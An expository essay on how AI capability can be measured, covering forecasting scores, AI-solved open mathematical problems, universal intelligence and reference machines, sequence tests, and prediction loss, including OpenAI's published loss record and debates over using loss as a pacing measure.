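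The example also shows that a perfect forecaster doesn't get a perfect score, because chance limits how good a score can be. For real events, nobody knows the best possible score. If superforecasters score 0.096 and a model scores 0.090, the model could still have a lot of room to improve, or it could already be as good as any forecaster can be. Forecasting can therefore show that a system is better than the best people, but not how close it is to the best possible score.

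Long-term forecasts are the hardest to test, although they matter most for many decisions. A forecast for 2040 cannot be scored until 2040, when the model that made it will be long obsolete. Paleka and colleagues therefore released 3,000 consistency checks on questions about events up to 2028. These checks can reveal some bad forecasts immediately, and once the outcomes are known, researchers will be able to measure how well the checks predicted accuracy.

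### Solving open problems

When Claude Opus 4.6 attempted the exam in February 2026, it gave the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as an example of a problem it couldn't solve. A proof made with AI settled the conjecture in November.

OpenAI released two other results that autumn. The first, in October, was an AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. That is half of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. The second, in November, was an AI proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier (2026) reported in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Multiplying two very large *n*-by-*n* grids of numbers therefore takes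 about *n*^2.25 operations. Over decades, people had lowered the best known exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the answer to be 2.

Open problems avoid the multiplication trick because nobody had the answer in advance. They also don't need the usual human baseline, since the record of failed attempts serves as one. People can check a solution they couldn't have found. A program such as Lean checks every step of a proof written in its formal language, however long it is and whoever wrote it.

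Marro and colleagues doubt that formal proof is a general solution. They argue that people have to trust the AI if its formal proof is too long to inspect, but they overlook the proof checker, a separate program that doesn't depend on the AI being right. Their better objections are that many tasks have no formal version, and that a flawless proof is useless if the formal statement doesn't mean what people think it means. Someone still has to read the statement, but that is far less work than reading the proof.

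Solving a problem sets a lower bound on what a system can do. That bound is more impressive if people had already tried hard to solve the problem. Generations of mathematicians worked on the Riemann hypothesis, whereas an obscure conjecture may have stayed open because only its author thought about it. The bound may also apply to a collaboration between people and AI rather than to the AI alone. Douglas, Gross and colleagues, the outside committee that accepted the Yang–Mills result, wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that the earlier human work on which the result rests had not been properly credited.

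Announcements also leave out most of the failures. A company that tries 1,000 problems and solves three can publish only the three. Epoch AI's collection of open problems makes such omissions easier to notice because anyone can see the list before a model attempts the problems. Epoch chose problems whose solutions a computer program can check, so mathematicians don't have to referee each attempt.

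Even so, the number of solved problems isn't a scale of ability. Two systems that have each solved five may have solved very different ones, and nobody can say how hard an unsolved problem is until someone solves it. We learn little from a failure, because the problem may be slightly or hopelessly out of reach, or have no solution. Each problem is also a proper test only once, because later models can read the published proof. The exponent of matrix multiplication is now known exactly, so even a far more capable system can't improve on 9/4.

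## Measures that make no reference to humans

A few measures of AI capability would give the same score however capable people were, unlike tests based on open problems, which depend on what people have failed to do. Exploitability measures how far a player is from perfect play, but it applies only to games. Universal intelligence, a theoretical measure, averages a system's success over every task that a computer could set. Prediction loss, which AI companies calculate routinely, measures how well a model predicts text. People wrote most of that text, but the score doesn't compare the model with them.

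### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the measure in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent's rule for choosing an action based on everything that has happened so far. An environment μ is anything that responds to actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze or a card game. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. The sum covers every environment of this kind that a computer could simulate.

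K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count most.

Suppose there are only three environments. A chess engine presses buttons at random when it isn't playing chess, while a simple learning program finds patterns in the buttons but always loses at chess.

| Environment | K | Weight | Engine's reward | Learner's reward |
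|---|---|---|---|---|
| The left button always pays | 2 | 1/4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| The left and right buttons pay alternately | 4 | 1/16 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Chess | 10 | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0 |

The engine scores 0.5/4 + 0.5/16 + 1/1,024 = 0.157, and the learner scores 1/4 + 1/16 = 0.313. Being the best chess player in the world adds less than 0.001 to the engine's score. Real programs for these environments would be much longer, but chess would still be the most complex of the three.

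Universal intelligence scores aren't capped at human level, but they can't exceed 1, because the weights add up to at most 1. Very capable systems would presumably do well in nearly all the simple environments and differ mainly in complicated ones, which have little weight even when combined. Their scores would therefore bunch up near the maximum, as students' scores do on an exam that is too easy.

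Nobody can calculate the score exactly, either. Showing that a program is the shortest for an environment requires ruling out every shorter program, and no general method can tell whether those that run for a very long time will ever finish.

### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program also depends on the language it is written in, which theorists call the *reference machine*. In a language with a built-in command for chess, the chess program might need one bit and the button games six and eight bits. The weights are then 1/2 for chess and 1/64 and 1/256 for the button games. The engine scores 0.510 and the learner 0.020, so their ranking reverses even though neither system has changed.

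Jan Leike and Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that for any agent a computer can run, even one that always presses the same button, some reference machine gives it a score as close to the maximum as anyone likes. They also showed that AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, gets the highest possible score on the reference machine it was designed for but can score close to the minimum on another.

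The choice of language can greatly change the weights. A common defence is that it can't change K by more than a constant, the length of a program that translates between the languages. That constant is negligible for an environment millions of bits long, but a translator of only 100 bits could still change a weight by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30.

A better defence is to require a very simple language, without a chess command or anything like it. This rules out the silliest cases, but there are many simple languages and no agreed way to choose between them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection to weighting environments still applies, because somebody has to choose the language that determines the weights.

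### Tests that people and programs can take

José Hernández-Orallo had begun work on a practical test of this kind in the 1990s. In the *C-test*, the test-taker continues a sequence of letters. The sequence a, d, g, j continues with m. The harder sequence a, a, z, c, y, e, x continues with g, because it alternates between letters going backwards from a and letters going forwards two at a time. Hernández-Orallo calculated the difficulty of each sequence from the programs that could generate it, using a computable version of complexity that also counts running time.

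People who took the C-test solved fewer of the sequences with higher calculated complexity, and their scores correlated strongly with their scores on an ordinary IQ test. The difficulty scale therefore predicted what people would find hard, even though it was built without using human results.

Sequence puzzles turned out to be a poor test of machines. In 2003 Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe described a program of about 960 lines that scored about as well as the average person on several published IQ tests. It had rules for common types of question and could do nothing else.

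Hernández-Orallo and Dowe responded with the *anytime test* (2010), in which the test-taker has to act and learn from rewards. Rewards can be negative, and random behaviour earns an average reward of zero in every environment. The test starts with simple environments and short time limits, then gets harder when the test-taker does well and easier when it does badly. An examiner can stop the test at any time and get an estimate, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs.

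In 2011 Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues gave people and a program a simplified version of a test meant to be equally fair to every possible mind. The program used Q-learning, a basic method that keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation. It did about as well as the people, but nobody concluded that it was as intelligent as a person. The environments were small and abstract, so people could make little use of their knowledge of the world, and a table was enough to learn the patterns. Such a test may miss most of what makes people capable in the world they live in.

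In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Joel Veness generated random programs in a tiny programming language, ran each one as an environment and averaged an agent's rewards across them. Short programs come up more often in a random draw, so simple environments get more weight without anyone calculating K. As the theory predicts, a random agent came last, versions of Q-learning did better, and an approximation of AIXI came first. However, all the agents were very limited by today's standards, and no people took the test.

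### Prediction loss

The first stage in making a language model is *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge amount of text. *Prediction loss* measures how badly it does so on text that it hasn't seen. If the model gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model gives "really" a probability of 10% after "I", then gives "like" 50% and "chocolate" 5%. The penalties are 2.30, 0.69 and 3.00, and the loss is their average, 2.00. *Perplexity* is *e* raised to the power of the loss, here about 7.4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between 7.4 equally likely tokens.

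A loss of zero would mean predicting every token with certainty, which is impossible for most text. If a story says that a coin came up heads, the best possible prediction for "heads" is 50%, which gives a loss of 0.69 on that token. The unpredictability of a text therefore sets a minimum loss, and only the loss above that minimum reflects the model's shortcomings.

Nobody knows the lowest possible loss for real text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated it at 1.69 for their mixture of web text by extrapolating from smaller models to an infinitely large one trained on infinite data. Such an estimate depends on the shape of the fitted curve and applies only to the kind of text used.

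In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess a text letter by letter. From the number of guesses they needed, he estimated the unpredictability of English at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter, compared with 4.75 if the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely.

Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022) that people did worse than even the smallest GPT-3 model that OpenAI offered, both at guessing the next token and on perplexity. That model was far worse than people at almost everything else, including simple arithmetic. The participants had little practice, so the study doesn't show what the best humans could do.

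### Why a steady fall needn't mean a steady gain

A model's loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens have little to do with difficult reasoning. Suppose that one token in 1,000 is the result of a hard calculation. A model that learns to do the calculation, and raises the probability of the right token from 1% to 90%, reduces its average loss by only 0.0045. Raising the probability of half of all tokens from 90% to 92%, perhaps by learning how programmers lay out their code, is a less useful improvement but reduces the loss by 0.011, more than twice as much.

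Long tasks create another mismatch between loss and ability. If a task requires 1,000 correct steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time, it almost never completes the task. At 99.9% per step it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.99% it succeeds 90% of the time. The first improvement lowers the loss per step by 0.009 and the second by only 0.0009, yet the second raises the success rate more.

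Gregory Lewis's essay on the y-axis of AI progress compares prediction loss to human reaction time. Both have natural units and a true zero, and both are related to intelligence, but someone who reacts twice as fast isn't twice as clever.

### OpenAI's loss record

AI companies have usually kept their loss figures private, but OpenAI published its own on 22 November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that developers should use perplexity as a shared measure of progress. The test text is internal OpenAI code that the company kept out of training, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

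The table combines its figures with those in *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026). The middle column converts each loss into the typical (geometric mean) probability the model gave to the correct token.

| Loss | Typical probability | Model or milestone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 47% | groundbreaking results in mathematics begin |
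| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities |

GPT-3.5 made mistakes in school mathematics, while a model with a loss of 0.76 started to resolve open problems. A reader could not infer so large a difference in ability from the figures 37% and 47%. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

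Because the floor is unknown, it is hard to say how much of the possible improvement has already happened. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 on OpenAI's code removed about half of the avoidable loss if the floor is 0.60, but only a quarter if it is 0.30.

METR analysed the record two days later in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which plots the 13 models' losses against their release dates and fits two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. The fit excludes an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

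Standard scaling laws, which predict loss from a model's size and the amount of training data, suggest a slowdown instead. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, doubling the number of parameters removes about a fifth of the loss due to limited model size, and the next doubling removes about a fifth of what remains. The acceleration is therefore notable even though the floor is unknown.

The sevenfold figure depends partly on the slow period before it. Loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which would take more than three years at 0.022 a year, and then hardly changed for almost three years, until GPT-5.2. A single line through both periods hides the early drop and the stall. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and that the new models applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so,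 the rapid fall is mostly a one-off catch-up. This explanation fits the data about as well as a lasting acceleration does, and the losses of models released in 2027 should help distinguish the two.

The measurement could also have affected the curve. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that the company may not have corrected for a new way of dividing text into tokens, introduced with GPT-4o. Suppose a passage of 250 tokens has a loss of 0.90 per token. If a new system divides it into 225 longer tokens, an equally accurate model would have a loss of 1.00 per token. An uncorrected change could therefore explain part of the stall after GPT-4, but not the fall in 2026, which came much later.

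A change in training data is harder to rule out. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that recent models train more on code, which should help them predict OpenAI's code whether or not they are more capable in general. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined model designs and training data from different years, and avoided this problem by comparing the models on ten benchmarks instead of by their loss on a fixed text. In their small-scale experiments, better data made training 12 times as efficient between 2019 and 2025, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the same is true of large models, better data has mattered most, and its effect is the one that a fixed test text measures least reliably.

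### Finding the link to ability

A language model's loss measures how well it predicts a text, without reference to human performance. If the text and its division into tokens stay the same, a fall in loss from 0.80 to 0.70 is the same improvement in prediction whether the model is below or above human level. Experiments are needed to find out what else the model can do at 0.70, and the answer changes as developers find new ways to use a pretrained model.

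Many of those improvements come from *reinforcement learning*, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to Pachocki, that the loss OpenAI published doesn't include this stage. According to The Rupture Brief, GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index, apparently a version of Epoch AI's. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that o3 scores 149 with roughly the same loss. At 14 index points a year, the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is about a year and a half of progress that doesn't show up in the loss figures.

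In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared loss with scores on the Epoch index for 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Loss and release date together explained 90% of the variation in the index. At a fixed loss, the index rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0), about half as fast as it rose for the best open-weight models.

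These results are the best evidence that loss can be a useful guide to ability, as long as someone keeps updating the conversion. They also partly resolve Ord's objection, because losses on code, web text and other material were strongly correlated and gave much the same result. But the 90% isn't due to loss alone, since the formula also used the release date. The leading closed models may also follow a different pattern. The Epoch index doesn't have a natural unit either, so the conversion links loss to benchmark performance rather than to a true amount of ability.

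Comparing companies is harder still. Anthropic published its own loss curve in December, but it tested its models on its own code, so the two companies' figures aren't comparable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think that an independent group could easily create a shared test text. They worry more about manipulation, because Pachocki wants companies to agree not to go below certain losses until they can monitor their models better. A very capable model could give the letter Z a probability of zero. Its loss on any text containing a Z would then be infinite, because that is the penalty for a token the model considers impossible. An auditor would catch that trick, but a company might find subtler ones.

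### The thermometer

Lewis compares AI measurement today with the early history of measuring temperature. People could feel that one thing was hotter than another long before they could say how much hotter. Early thermometers had limited ranges, since mercury freezes and alcohol boils, and they disagreed at temperatures where both worked. If a mercury and an alcohol thermometer are both marked 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water, with even divisions between, the alcohol reads only about 44 when the mercury reads 50, and there was no way to tell from the two liquids which was right.

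Physicists solved the problem by improving their instruments and their theories together. In the 19th century, they used thermodynamics to define temperature in a way that doesn't depend on any liquid. If an ideal heat engine takes in 400 joules from a hot source and gives off 300 to a cold one, the two temperatures are in the ratio 4 to 3, whatever the engine is made of.

AI researchers have some advantages over psychologists who study people. They can reset a model, test it thousands of times without tiring it, and remove parts of it to see what changes. Lewis also finds the scaling laws for prediction loss "pretty lawlike" and suggests they might be signs of a deeper theory, as the ideal engine was for the theory of heat.

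But Lewis doubts that AI measurement will go the same way, for reasons that seem strong. People mostly agree about what is hotter, but their impressions of AI progress differ widely. Mercury and alcohol thermometers differ by a few degrees, while measures of AI progress give curves of entirely different shapes. From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, OpenAI's prediction loss was nearly flat while time horizons grew from minutes to hours. AI also has few fixed points for checking a scale, like the freezing and boiling points of water. The loss of 0.76 at which models began to solve open mathematical problems is a candidate, but it applies only to OpenAI's models and its private code.
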